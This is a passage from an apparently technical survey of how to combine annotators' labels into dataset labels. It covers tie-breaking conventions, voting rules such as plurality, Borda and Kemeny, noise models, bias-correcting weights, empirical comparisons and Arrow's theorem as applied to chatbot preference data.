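| 2 | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 8.0% | about 0.001% |

Real tie rates can be close to these. *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, by Qing, Endriss and colleagues, reports 65 ties (8.1%) among 800 pairs of texts with ten labels each. Endriss took the SPD example from this dataset. Rates can also be much lower. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators judged whether one statement supported or attacked another and tied on 1.2% of these labels. The formula gives 7.9% for twelve annotators at competence 0.7. It assumes that all items are equally hard, but a real dataset contains easy items that almost never tie and hard ones on which annotators do little better than guessing. Tied items are therefore harder than average, and any convention for breaking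 ties mostly affects hard items.

At competence 0.5, quadrupling the number of annotators only about halves the rate of ties. At 0.7, the rate falls exponentially as annotators are added. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) found a similar difference for full rankings of three or more options. In Xia's model, an adversary gives each voter the least favourable underlying preferences from a fixed set, and independent random noise then produces the rankings. For the best resolute rules, the probability of violating anonymity or neutrality falls exponentially as voters are added if the adversary can't perfectly balance the options. Otherwise it falls more slowly, as a power of the number of voters.

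How quickly the probability of a violation falls as the number of voters n grows depends on the tie-break. Suppose the adversary can make all rankings equally likely. If a rule such as the Borda count breaks ties by a fixed order of the options or by one fixed person's ranking, the probability can be as high as order n^(−1/2). Xia's alternative breaks ties with the most frequent ranking among those whose count no other ranking shares. For m options, its rate is at most of order n^(−m!/4), which is n^(−1.5) for three options and n^(−6) for four. With three options, quadrupling the number of voters would cut this bound to an eighth but only halve the rate for a fixed order.

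These results describe large groups, and we can conclude very little from them about panels of three or five annotators. Xia's tie-break also doesn't help with single labels, because two tied labels have identical counts and the item's row contains nothing else to distinguish them.

### What the data can settle

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) separates the part of a tie-break that the data determine from the part that somebody has to supply. It starts from standings that contain ties, along with any other data the rule may use. Two tied options belong to the same group if we can rename the options so that one takes the other's place while the standings and the data stay the same. If "insult" and "threat" get two votes each and "spam" gets one, the first two form one group and "spam" forms another.

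Feys proves that if any group contains more than one option, no tie-break can both produce a complete order and treat all options alike. By a second theorem, every tie-break that produces a complete order without mixing the groups combines the grouping, which the data fix, with an order within each group and an order among groups that are tied in the standings. Feys calls both orders arbitrary.

That is correct for the order within a group but too strong for the order between groups. In one of Feys's examples, four options start level in the standings and form two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. All eight voters rank a and b above c and d. Feys counts eight possible orders and considers none better justified than the others, although four of them put c and d first. A rule that follows unanimous preferences would exclude those four, leaving only the order within each group arbitrary.

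For annotation, this suggests using all the relevant data before resorting to anything arbitrary, and the annotators' labels on other items are relevant data. On the 800 pairs of texts, Qing and colleagues compared plurality with four bias-correcting rules of the kind that Endriss and Fernández proposed, and with a fifth rule that weights annotators by how often they agree with the plurality label. Plurality left 65 ties and the weighted rules left none. These rules are still anonymous and label-neutral, but they give up item independence. (If the annotators' records were perfect mirror images of each other across the whole dataset, the 2–2 argument would apply again, but that is very unlikely in a large dataset.)

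Plurality matched the expert labels on 85.6% of items and the best weighted rule on 93.3%, but Qing and colleagues counted every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random would get about half of them right and raise plurality to roughly 89.7%. So about half of the weighted rule's advantage comes from counting ties as errors.

### Conventions for the remaining ties

Builders who look at one item at a time, or whose other data don't help, need a convention. Each of the usual ones gives up something different:

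| Convention | What it gives up | What happens to tied items |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | determinism | They divide evenly between the tied labels on average, which adds noise to the hard items |
| Fixed label order | label neutrality | The label that comes first in the order gains items for reasons unrelated to the task |
| Cautious label | label neutrality | The label that is more dangerous to miss gains items |
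| Extra annotator | the fixed number of labels per item | They follow one more ordinary judgement |
| Expert adjudication | anonymity | They follow one person's standard |
| Discarding the item | a result for every profile | They disappear, so the dataset becomes easier |
| Returning the tied set | resoluteness | They stay visible, but ordinary single-label training can't use them |

A random draw is even-handed only in that it gives each tied label the same chance. Snorkel AI's *Aggregate annotations*, documentation for a commercial labelling platform, describes a random choice with a preset seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The seed makes the result reproducible, but the label still depends on an arbitrary number. Qing and colleagues returned "undecided" instead because they didn't want randomly chosen labels in a linguistic resource.

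Software defaults can determine how ties are handled without the builders noticing. In version 0.9.0, Snorkel, an open-source tool that combines votes from labelling programs, chose randomly among tied labels by default. By version 0.9.3, it abstained by default. A team that upgraded without changing its own code could find that its tied items no longer had labels.

Breaking ties by a fixed label order, such as the alphabetical one in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, has the same formal defect as a cautious default, but only the cautious default has a reason behind it. Belay and colleagues describe AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in African languages with the labels abuse, hate and neutral. Three or four annotators labelled each text, and in five of the languages the tie-breaking rule gave priority to "hate" in 2–2 ties. This raises the share of texts labelled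 "hate" in those five languages, so part of any difference from the other languages may come from the number of annotators.

The cautious way to break a tie depends on the task. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers songs, marks a category of toxicity as present when annotators tie on whether it is, and chooses the higher level when they tie on severity. When annotators mark spans of text, Snorkel AI resolves ties in favour of the negative label to avoid false positives such as stray spaces.

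Some projects let one of the existing annotators break the tie. For some labels, the Punjabi dataset uses a predetermined order of annotators, which breaks anonymity. *SynthAVE* chooses the label backed by whichever tied judge was most accurate on a sample the project had checked. Like other weights based on records, this rule breaks item independence rather than anonymity. With so few ties, the choice barely affects overall accuracy.

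With two possible labels and four annotators per item, paying for a fifth annotator only on the 2–2 items gives the same labels as majority rule with five annotators on every item, because a fifth label can't overturn a 3–1 or 4–0 result. This assumes the fifth person would answer the same way in either case. If a tenth of the items are tied, the project pays for a tenth as many extra labels as it would if the fifth person labeled everything. With three possible labels, the new annotator may choose the third one and leave a 2–2–1 tie. Belay and colleagues use a third or fifth annotator to break ties within their groups.

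Asking the same people again is less convincing. In *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of news events, when all three coders disagree, they repeat the work until at least two agree. If only one disagrees, that person sees the others' answers and reconsiders, which may produce conformity rather than a better answer. If the disagreement persists, an expert decides and may choose an answer that no coder gave. The expert can therefore overrule a two-to-one majority, which goes well beyond breaking ties.

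Expert adjudication lets one person decide the hardest items. A senior researcher settled the 152 three-way disagreements in *SafeTutors*. For *CroissantMiner* (2026), which collects descriptions of machine-learning datasets, a senior author settled 140 of 3,060 entries (4.6%). This works well if the question has a correct answer that the expert is more likely to know, but if the question is whether a joke is offensive, the adjudicator's standard replaces an evenly divided opinion. *Swiss4Arg* also used an adjudicator, for 107 ties, but it released every original annotation, so other researchers can apply a different convention.

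Discarding an item makes sense when the item is defective. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) excludes texts with irreconcilable ambiguity, such as a logical contradiction or an unclear target. But it also justifies the exclusion on the grounds that difficult cases would artificially lower the measured agreement between annotators. If the classifier will be used on such texts, the lower figure is more informative.

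Readers often can't tell which tie-breaking convention a project used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language researchers reported their annotation between 2018 and 2025, sorts their methods into categories that include majority vote, expert adjudication and a third annotator. A paper that reports only a majority vote fits the first category whether the project broke ties by coin toss or by choosing the cautious label.

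### A thousand comments with a hundred ties

Suppose four annotators label each of 1,000 comments as toxic or acceptable. The majority label is toxic for 300 comments and acceptable for 600, and the other 100 are tied. To count errors, suppose also that each comment has a correct label and that 30 of the tied comments are toxic.

| Convention | Comments labelled toxic | Errors on the tied comments |
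|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 350 of 1,000 (35%) on average | 15 toxic comments missed and 35 acceptable ones flagged, on average |
| Ties count as toxic | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | No toxic comments missed and 70 acceptable ones flagged |
| Ties discarded | 300 of 900 (33.3%) | None, but the dataset loses all 100 comments |

Compared with the coin toss, the cautious convention avoids 15 misses but adds 35 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. If there is no correct answer, the last column is meaningless, and a soft label of 50% describes the tied comments better than any of the three conventions.

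The convention also changes how accurate a classifier appears to be. A classifier that agrees with 95% of the 900 clear labels has an accuracy of 95% if the builders discard the ties. If they toss coins, its expected accuracy drops to 90.5%, because it matches half of the 100 tied labels on average, whatever it answers. If they count ties as toxic, its accuracy is 95.5% when it flags all the tied comments and 85.5% when it flags none, although either answer agrees with exactly half of the annotators on each tied comment.

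## How the choice of rule changes the label

A tie-breaking convention affects only items with tied votes. The choice of rule can affect other items too, because two reasonable rules can produce different labels from the same annotations even when neither results in a tie.

### One comment and five rules

Suppose nine annotators check a comment against a platform's guidelines, and each ranks three labels from the best fit to the worst:

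| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | acceptable | borderline | violating |
| 3 | violating | borderline | acceptable |
| 2 | borderline | violating | acceptable |

Five common rules give three different labels:

| Rule | How it works | Counts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The label with the most first choices wins | acceptable 4, violating 3, borderline 2 | acceptable |
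| Runoff | The label with the fewest first choices drops out, and its supporters' votes go to their next choice | borderline drops out, then violating 5, acceptable 4 | violating |
| Borda count | A first choice earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1 | borderline 20, acceptable 17, violating 17 | borderline |
| Pairwise majority | The label that beats every other label head to head wins | borderline beats acceptable 5–4 and violating 6–3 | borderline |
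| Median | The first choices go in order of severity, and the middle one wins | four acceptable, two borderline, three violating, so the fifth is borderline | borderline |

Plurality labels the comment "acceptable" even though five of the nine annotators put that label last. The runoff eliminates "borderline" because only two annotators put it first, although it would have beaten either of the other labels in the final. "Borderline" wins under the Borda count because seven annotators put it second, so the result depends on how much a second choice is worth. If a first choice counts 1, a third 0 and a second some fraction s, then "acceptable" has 4 points, "borderline" has 2 + 7s and "violating" has 3 + 2s. "Acceptable" wins if s is below 2/7, and "borderline" wins if it is above. Plurality is equivalent to setting s at 0, and the Borda count to setting it at 1/2. The rankings give no reason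 to prefer one value of s to another.

The median needs only one label from each annotator, but the labels must have a natural order. It amounts to two majority votes: the annotators decide 5–4 that the comment is worse than acceptable and 6–3 that it is not violating. The median isn't label-neutral, because if everyone who chose "acceptable" had chosen "borderline" and vice versa, the middle label would still be "borderline". That is a tolerable drawback when the labels form a scale of severity, but the rule makes no sense for "insult", "threat" and "spam". Here it agrees with pairwise majority because nobody ranks "borderline" last. Everyone who thinks the comment is worse than acceptable therefore prefers "borderline" to "acceptable", and everyone who thinks it is less than violating prefers "borderline" to "violating".

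Most datasets contain only first choices, so their builders could use plurality or the median but not the other three rules. Bachmann and colleagues point out that moving beyond plurality often requires collecting more information from each annotator.

Developers can also use one of these rules without choosing it. When they train a chatbot on pairwise comparisons, the usual method fits a score to each answer so that larger differences in score predict clearer preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when annotators disagree, the best-fitting scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores, meaning the probability that an annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. For the nine annotators above, that probability is 11/18 for "borderline" and 8/18 for each of the other labels. The Borda score rewards being widely acceptable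 over having strong support from some people, and it also depends on which alternatives the developers draw. (No other ranking rule would escape every such difficulty, as Arrow's theorem shows.)

### Pooled votes and group majorities

With two labels, grouping the votes differently can be enough to change the result. Take the three contractors from the discussion of anonymity, with three annotators each:

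| | Toxic | Acceptable | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 2 | 1 | toxic |
| Contractor 2 | 2 | 1 | toxic |
| Contractor 3 | 0 | 3 | acceptable |
| All nine annotators | 4 | 5 | acceptable |

The comment is acceptable under the pooled vote but toxic under a majority of the three team majorities. The two rules disagree only when one label narrowly wins two teams and gets no votes in the third. This isn't rare on contested comments, since 54 (10.5%) of the 512 ways nine people can answer have this pattern. With five teams of five, a label can win a majority of teams with nine of the 25 votes, and the share it needs falls towards a quarter as the teams grow in number and size.

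A project might count team majorities without thinking of this as a voting rule. If each contractor delivers one agreed label per comment and the builders take the most common label, the builders can't tell a 2–1 team from a 3–0 team. They therefore can't find the comments on which pooling the individual votes would have given a different label.

### Choosing a rule from how annotators err

If each item has a correct label, builders can choose between rules by modeling how annotators make mistakes and using the rule that best recovers the correct label. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) develop this approach in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. A *noise model* gives the probability of every possible annotation for each possible correct label. The *likelihood* of a label is the probability of the observed annotations if that label were correct, and a maximum-likelihood rule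 picks the label with the highest likelihood.

Take the contractors' comment, and suppose that every annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the comment is acceptable, five annotators were right and four were wrong, and this particular row of labels has probability 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴. If it is toxic, the probability is 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁵. The first number is 7/3 times the second, so the pooled majority is also the more likely label. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the general argument for any competence above one half that all annotators share. (If competence differs, the best rule gives the annotators different weights.)

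Now suppose that the members of a team sometimes discuss a comment and all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. A 2–1 split can come only from independent judgements, so the two split teams' labels together still favour "toxic" by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The unanimous team's labels are now weaker evidence, because all three may come from one shared judgement. If teams discuss more than about 17% of comments, the unanimous labels favour "acceptable" by less than 5.4 to 1, and "toxic" becomes the more likely label. Whether the pooled majority or the majority of team majorities gives the more likely label therefore depends on how often teams discuss comments.

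The most accurate rule also depends on how common each label is. Purificato and colleagues consider an odd number of equally reliable annotators whose error rate is below one half and the same for both labels. They prove that majority rule picks the more probable label for every item if and only if the error rate is lower than the share of the rarer label. Suppose three annotators each make mistakes 10% of the time and only 2% of comments are toxic. A comment with a 2–1 vote for "toxic" then has only about a 16% chance of being toxic, so "acceptable" is the better guess. A 3–0 vote raises the chance to about 94%, so the most accurate rule in this case calls a comment toxic only when all three annotators do.

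With three labels, the noise model can decide between plurality and the Borda count. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives a simple model for plurality, in which annotators choose the correct label with some probability and every wrong label with the same smaller probability. Conitzer and Sandholm have a construction that works for any rule that awards points for places in a ranking: the probability that an annotator puts the correct label in a given place doubles with each extra point for that place. Applied to the nine rankings above, it gives:

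| Rule | Chance that an annotator ranks the correct label first, second, third | Likelihoods of acceptable, borderline and violating | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 : 1 : 2 | acceptable |
| Borda count | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1 : 8 : 1 | borderline |

The important difference between the models is where annotators put the correct label when they don't put it first. In the model for plurality, they are equally likely to put it second or last, while in the model for the Borda count, they are twice as likely to put it second as last. A builder who has some comments with known labels can count how often annotators put the correct label in each position.

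Condorcet instead assumed that an annotator orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability, above one half, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. He solved the cases of two and three options. Two centuries later, Peyton Young solved the general case and arrived at a rule John Kemeny had already proposed, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise orderings. Nine annotators ranking three labels produce 27 pairwise orderings. The ranking borderline–violating–acceptable contradicts 11 of them, fewer than any other, while acceptable–borderline–violating, the ranking that the largest group of annotators gave, contradicts 13. If annotators order each pair correctly with probability 0.7 and all rankings were equally likely beforehand, there is an 82% chance that "borderline" is the best label.

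Some rules have no noise model of this kind. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if annotators err independently and in the same way, the runoff is not the maximum-likelihood rule for picking a winner under any model. Their proof uses two batches of 13 votes, which we can write as labels:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable, borderline, violating | 6 | 3 |
| borderline, acceptable, violating | 4 | 0 |
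| borderline, violating, acceptable | 0 | 4 |
| violating, borderline, acceptable | 3 | 6 |

In batch 1, "violating" drops out and "borderline" beats "acceptable" by 7–6. In batch 2, "acceptable" drops out and "borderline" beats "violating" by 7–6. But when the builders merge the batches, "borderline" has only eight first choices against nine for each of the others, so it drops out. A maximum-likelihood rule can't produce this reversal. The likelihood of a label given all 26 rankings is the product of its likelihoods in the two batches, so a label whose likelihood is highest in both is also highest overall.

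That is a good reason not to use a runoff when labels are evidence about a correct answer. It also counts against Copeland's rule, which ranks options by pairwise wins minus losses and fails a similar test with five options. Pairwise majority passes the test when one option beats all the others in both batches, because its margins add together when the batches are combined.

Conitzer and Sandholm also show that having a noise model for which a rule is the maximum-likelihood rule is not enough to justify the rule. If annotators' errors need not be independent, every rule has such a model. We can construct one by assuming that the rule is always right, which means giving probability zero to every profile on which it would choose the wrong answer.

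The maximum-likelihood argument determines the rule only after the builders have chosen a noise model, so a disagreement about rules becomes a disagreement about how annotators err. This is progress when the builders can test their claims about those errors. Endriss and Fernández mention an experiment in which Mao and colleagues measured crowdworkers' errors by giving them tasks with known answers. But if a project has three labels per comment and no known answers, its assumptions about annotators' independence and competence are mostly guesses.

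A builder can depend less on one exact noise model by looking for rules that work under many. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) study rules such as Kemeny's, which return a ranking whenever a majority supports its order for every pair. They prove that, given enough votes, all these rules find the true ranking under any noise model in which rankings become less likely the more pairs they get wrong. Under Condorcet's model, the number of votes these rules need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, while plurality needs exponentially many to recover the whole ranking. Plurality does far better when the aim is only to find the best option. These guarantees are of little help to a project with three annotators per item.

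The approach doesn't apply directly to judgements with no correct answer, since there are no errors to model, but its mathematics has a counterpart there. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* cites a theorem that a rule maximizes likelihood under some noise model if and only if it maximizes the voters' total utility under some measure of utility. We can read Borda points as evidence about which label is correct or as amounts of satisfaction with the result. The count is the same either way, so the builders have to decide which reading fits their task.

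### Correcting for annotators' habits

The rules so far use only the labels for one item. Kruger and colleagues defined four rules that also use each annotator's habits. All four add up weighted votes, and all reduce the weight of a label that the annotator uses often. Let f be the share of all labels in the dataset that are, say, "toxic", let fᵢ be the share among annotator i's own labels, and let K be the number of possible labels. The last two columns show the weights for an annotator who marks 80% of comments toxic when 60% of all labels are "toxic":

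| Rule | Weight | A "toxic" label | An "acceptable" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-based | 1 + f − fᵢ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ratio-based | f / fᵢ | 0.75 | 2 |
| Complement-based | 1 + 1/K − fᵢ | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Inverse-based | 1 / fᵢ | 1.25 | 5 |

Weights never exceed 2 under the difference-based and complement-based rules, but they have no upper limit under the other two. Under the inverse-based rule, an annotator who uses a label once in 200 items gets a weight of 200 for it, which is enough to overturn almost any majority.

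The difference-based rule has no effect when there are two labels and every annotator labels every item. In that case, a "toxic" vote has weight 1 + (f − fᵢ) and an "acceptable" vote has weight 1 − (f − fᵢ). The weighted lead of "toxic" over "acceptable" therefore equals the unweighted lead plus the sum of f − fᵢ over all annotators, which is zero because f is the average of the fᵢ.

Kruger and colleagues tested the rules on 300 questions from recorded telephone conversations. Sixty-three crowdworkers labelled the questions as yes–no, "wh" (such as "What area do you live in?"), declarative or rhetorical, and each question received ten labels. The researchers compared the results with expert labels. In the table, precision is the share of questions a rule labelled rhetorical that the experts also labelled rhetorical, and recall is the share of the experts' rhetorical questions that the rule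 found.

| Rule | Agreement with experts | Precision for rhetorical questions | Recall for rhetorical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 85.7% | 90% | 42% |
| Difference-based | 86.7% | 91% | 44% |
| Ratio-based | 87.0% | 91% | 47% |
| Complement-based | 87.0% | 88% | 49% |
| Inverse-based | 87.7% | 72% | 73% |

The overall gain is small. The inverse-based rule agrees with the experts on about six more questions than plurality does, and Kruger and colleagues counted plurality's seven ties as errors. If those ties were broken by coin toss and half came out right, the gap would shrink to two or three questions.

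The kinds of errors changed much more. About 45 of the questions were rhetorical. Plurality correctly labelled roughly 19 of them and the inverse-based rule roughly 33, but the inverse-based rule also labelled about 13 other questions rhetorical, compared with two for plurality. Somebody studying rhetorical questions might well accept the extra false positives in order to find more of them, but probably not if they needed examples with few errors.

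The rules differ here because nearly all the annotators were reluctant to call a question rhetorical. The difference-based and ratio-based rules compare each annotator with the rest, so they can't correct a habit that everybody shares. The inverse-based rule gives any rare label enough extra weight for a few perceptive annotators to outvote the others.

Endriss and Fernández ran a similar test a year earlier on the 800 pairs of texts that provided the SPD example, using labels from 164 workers. Majority rule with random tie-breaking matched the expert labels on 89.7% of pairs, the difference-based rule on 91.5%, and the rule that drops frequent dissenters on 92.5%. The last rule's result depends on how many disagreements it allows. With a limit of 15 it beat majority rule, but with a limit of zero it reached only 86.6%.

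Endriss and Fernández also tried a much simpler change, resolving all 65 ties as "no". Majority rule then matched the experts on 91.9% of pairs, slightly more than the difference-based rule. This tie-break also corrected a shared bias, since the workers had answered "yes" in about 57% of their labels although "yes" was correct for exactly half of the pairs. Nobody could have known that "no" was the better tie-break without some expert labels.

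Rules with similar accuracy can also assign different labels to the same items. The rules that scored 91.5% and 92.5% disagreed on 5.2% of the pairs, about 42 of the 800. Both experiments are early demonstrations on a few hundred items. They show that the choice of rule can change the labels, but they are too small to establish which rule is generally best.

### Recent comparisons on the same labels

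Later studies have more data, and several look beyond the labels to the scores of AI systems. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, applied three rules to human ratings in four datasets. Two were majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method. The third, their own rule, also estimates each annotator's error rates but gives partial credit where the correct rating is uncertain. The table compares their rule with majority vote:

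| Dataset | Rated outputs | Systems compared | Largest change in a system's score (scale 0 to 1, except ConvAbuse, 0 to 2) | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 960 | 6 | 0.144 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2,894 | 2 | 0.039 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 953 | 2 | 0.044 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 39 | 6 | 0.148 | 5 |

On MT-Bench, all three rules put the chatbots in the same order, although annotators agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of the answers. The gaps between the chatbots changed, however. The third-placed chatbot led the fourth by 0.266 under majority vote and by 0.156 under the partial-credit rule. The choice of rule therefore doesn't matter here to somebody who only wants to know which chatbot is better, but it does matter to somebody deciding whether the better one is worth a higher price.

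The five changes of rank on the medical summaries come from a small dataset, with only two annotators and between four and eight summaries per system. The system that moved from second place to first had five summaries. With so few, a change in the rating of one or two is enough to reorder the systems, so a different sample could easily have reordered them too.

Purificato and colleagues compared eight rules on six crowdsourced datasets with expert labels. On a balanced two-label dataset of 500 items, majority rule gave every item the same label as a benchmark rule that was given the annotators' average error rates and how common each label was. Both were right 94.2% of the time, as were four of the more complicated rules. On a dataset with 700 items and ten labels, majority rule was right 70.7% of the time and a weighted majority rule 79.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least about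 60 items.

Those results also show that it is risky to choose a complicated rule for its reputation. Dawid–Skene did best on one dataset, where it scored 94.0% against 90.5% for majority rule. On two others it did about as well as guessing, scoring 50.2% where there were two possible labels and 10.3% where there were ten. The method had probably failed to fit the data properly, but a team with no expert labels might not have noticed.

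Other studies found little or no change. *FiRE* (2026), which tests language models as judges of translations, got similar results whether it compared the models with the majority of three annotators or with each annotator. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, annotators said whether one answer was much better than another, slightly better, or tied. Ignoring the difference between "much" and "slightly" left the ranking of the models unchanged. When most annotators prefer the same system by a clear margin, almost any sensible rule will put it first.

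Asking annotators for more information creates more ways to combine their answers. In *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged how replies on social media responded to rumours, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a second choice if they were unsure. If two annotators choose "comment" with confidence 2 and a third chooses "rejecting" with confidence 5, plurality gives "comment" but a confidence-weighted vote gives "rejecting". *SCRum-9* compares eight methods, five of which produce soft labels. The lowest average similarity between any two was 0.863 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues released the raw annotations with all eight methods because they didn't think any one was necessarily best.

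A comparison with expert labels can favour the rule that was used to produce those labels. In *Clinical Annotations for Automatic Stuttering Severity Assessment*, Valente, Marew and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians mark moments of stuttering and compared four ways of combining their annotations with a set of consensus labels. Majority vote scored 0.76 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the other rules scored 0.71 or 0.72. But the clinicians had discussed only the cases on which no two of them agreed. In all other cases the consensus label was the majority label, which gave majority vote an advantage. Despite this, majority vote scored lower than the best single clinician, who scored 0.79, and was worse than the other three rules at identifying prolonged sounds.

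For many projects, the final test of a rule is whether its labels train a better model, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that models for recognizing vehicles in Indian traffic did better when trained on majority labels than on labels from STAPLE, a method that estimates annotators' reliability. In the simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Dawid–Skene labels improved one type of classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 compared with majority labels. With three votes per item, classifiers trained on labels from votes weighted by estimated reliability tied with those trained on majority labels in 29 of 30 comparisons.

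## Arrow's theorem for rankings and comparisons

Majority rule can't always turn annotators' rankings into a collective ranking. In the earlier example of a cycle, three annotators rank three chatbot answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each answer loses to another by two votes to one. Any collective ranking must overrule at least one of these majorities. The order A-B-C, for example, goes against the two annotators who prefer C to A.

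Arrow's theorem shows that no method of settling each pair separately can both respect unanimous preferences and always produce a ranking, unless one annotator settles every pair. This applies even if the method weights the annotators or requires a larger majority.

### The theorem

The theorem applies when two or more annotators each rank the same three or more options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, state its conditions for voters. For annotators, they are:

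- **Unrestricted profiles:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Transitive ranking:** the result compares every pair of options and contains no cycles. It may contain ties.
- **Unanimity:** if every annotator prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how annotators order A and B.

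Every rule that meets these four conditions is a dictatorship, which here means that the collective ranking follows all of one annotator's preferences.

Arrow's theorem still applies when a project collects comparisons instead of rankings. A ranking contains the annotator's choice for every pair, so a project could apply any rule for comparisons to rankings. If a rule for comparisons met all four conditions without a dictator, it would also do so for rankings, which the theorem rules out.

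### A proof through decisive groups

A group of annotators is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others prefer. The proof shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and then that any decisive group of two or more annotators contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose that everyone in a group prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the result puts A above B. By independence, the result puts A above B whenever the two sides disagree in this way. Now let everyone in the group rank A over B over C, and let everyone else put B first and order A and C however they like. The result still puts A above B, and by unanimity it puts B above C, so it must put A above C. This holds however the others order A and C, and by independence the position of B doesn't affect how the result orders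 A and C. The group is therefore decisive for A over C.

By a similar argument, the group is decisive for C over B. This time the group ranks C over A over B, while the others put A last and rank B and C in either order. Repeating the two arguments with the new pairs shows that the group is decisive for every pair.

By unanimity, all the annotators together form a decisive group. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Let one part rank A-B-C and the other B-C-A, and let everyone outside the group rank C-A-B. This is the cycle from the start of the section, with groups in place of single annotators. Both parts prefer B to C, so the result puts B above C. There are then two possibilities:

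- If the result puts A above C, the part that ranked A-B-C has won that pair against everyone else, so it is decisive for every pair.
- Otherwise C is at least level with A, so B is above A. The part that ranked B-C-A has won that pair against everyone else, so it is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can repeat the split until only one annotator is left, and that annotator is a dictator.

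Under majority rule with three annotators, any two of them are decisive, but no single annotator is. The proof implies that such a rule can't always return a ranking, and the cycle is a profile where it fails.

### What the conditions mean in labelling

A rule need not give a result for every profile if some combinations of rankings never occur. This happens, for example, when all the annotators judge the answers by length and differ only in the length they prefer.

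Unanimity is hard to reject when the rankings record people's judgements. But when there is a correct answer, all the annotators can make the same mistake. Nearly all the crowdworkers in Kruger and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to call a question rhetorical. A builder who knows about such a bias may have good reason to overrule even a unanimous panel.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that choose a single winner or a set of acceptable options. A project that needs only the best answer, not a complete ranking, therefore still faces similar limits.

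The ban on dictatorship is very weak. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that a rule that gives two people all the power satisfies it, although hardly anyone would call that rule democratic. When the labels are evidence, a dictatorship can be sensible. If one dermatologist is far more accurate than the rest of the panel, using only that person's labels may give the most accurate diagnoses.

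### Independence and a third answer

Suppose seven annotators compare a short answer, A, with a detailed one, B. Four prefer A and three prefer B, so A wins. The developers then add C, a padded version of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |

Under the Borda count, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, B now wins with 17 points to A's 15 and C's 10. B overtook A because the developers added C, which nobody ranks first, even though no one changed their mind about A and B.

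Adding enough answers can overturn much larger majorities. Suppose that eight of ten annotators prefer A to B, and the developers add several padded versions of B that everyone ranks just below B. An answer gets a point each time an annotator ranks another answer below it, which is equivalent to the usual count. With three padded versions, A and B tie at 32 points. With four, B wins by 42 to 40. The effect depends on annotators reliably ranking the padded versions below B. If they were evenly split between B and each padded version, A would stay ahead.

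This is the best argument for independence in chatbot training. Annotators usually see answers sampled from a model, and a model often produces many versions of the same answer. Without independence, the order of two answers can depend on what else the developers happened to sample, and on whether annotators report their preferences truthfully. If A's four supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 15 points to C's 14 and B's 13. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that annotators whose comparisons train a chatbot can have the same incentive to misreport.

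The best argument against independence is that comparisons with a third answer can be evidence about the first two. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

Suppose A beats B by 12–11, B beats C by 13–10, and C beats A by 15–8. If there is a correct ranking and voters make mistakes, the one-vote lead of A over B is weak evidence that A is better. The larger majorities for B over C and for C over A together suggest that B is better than A. Under Condorcet's noise model, in which voters order each pair correctly with the same probability, the most likely ranking is B-C-A, although most voters prefer A to B. A rule that satisfies independence has to ignore the votes involving C when it ranks A against B.

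The case is weaker when there is no correct answer. Someone who ranks ten other answers between B and A may have a stronger preference between the two than someone who ranks B and A next to each other. But the gap also depends on how many similar answers the developers included, as the padded versions show.

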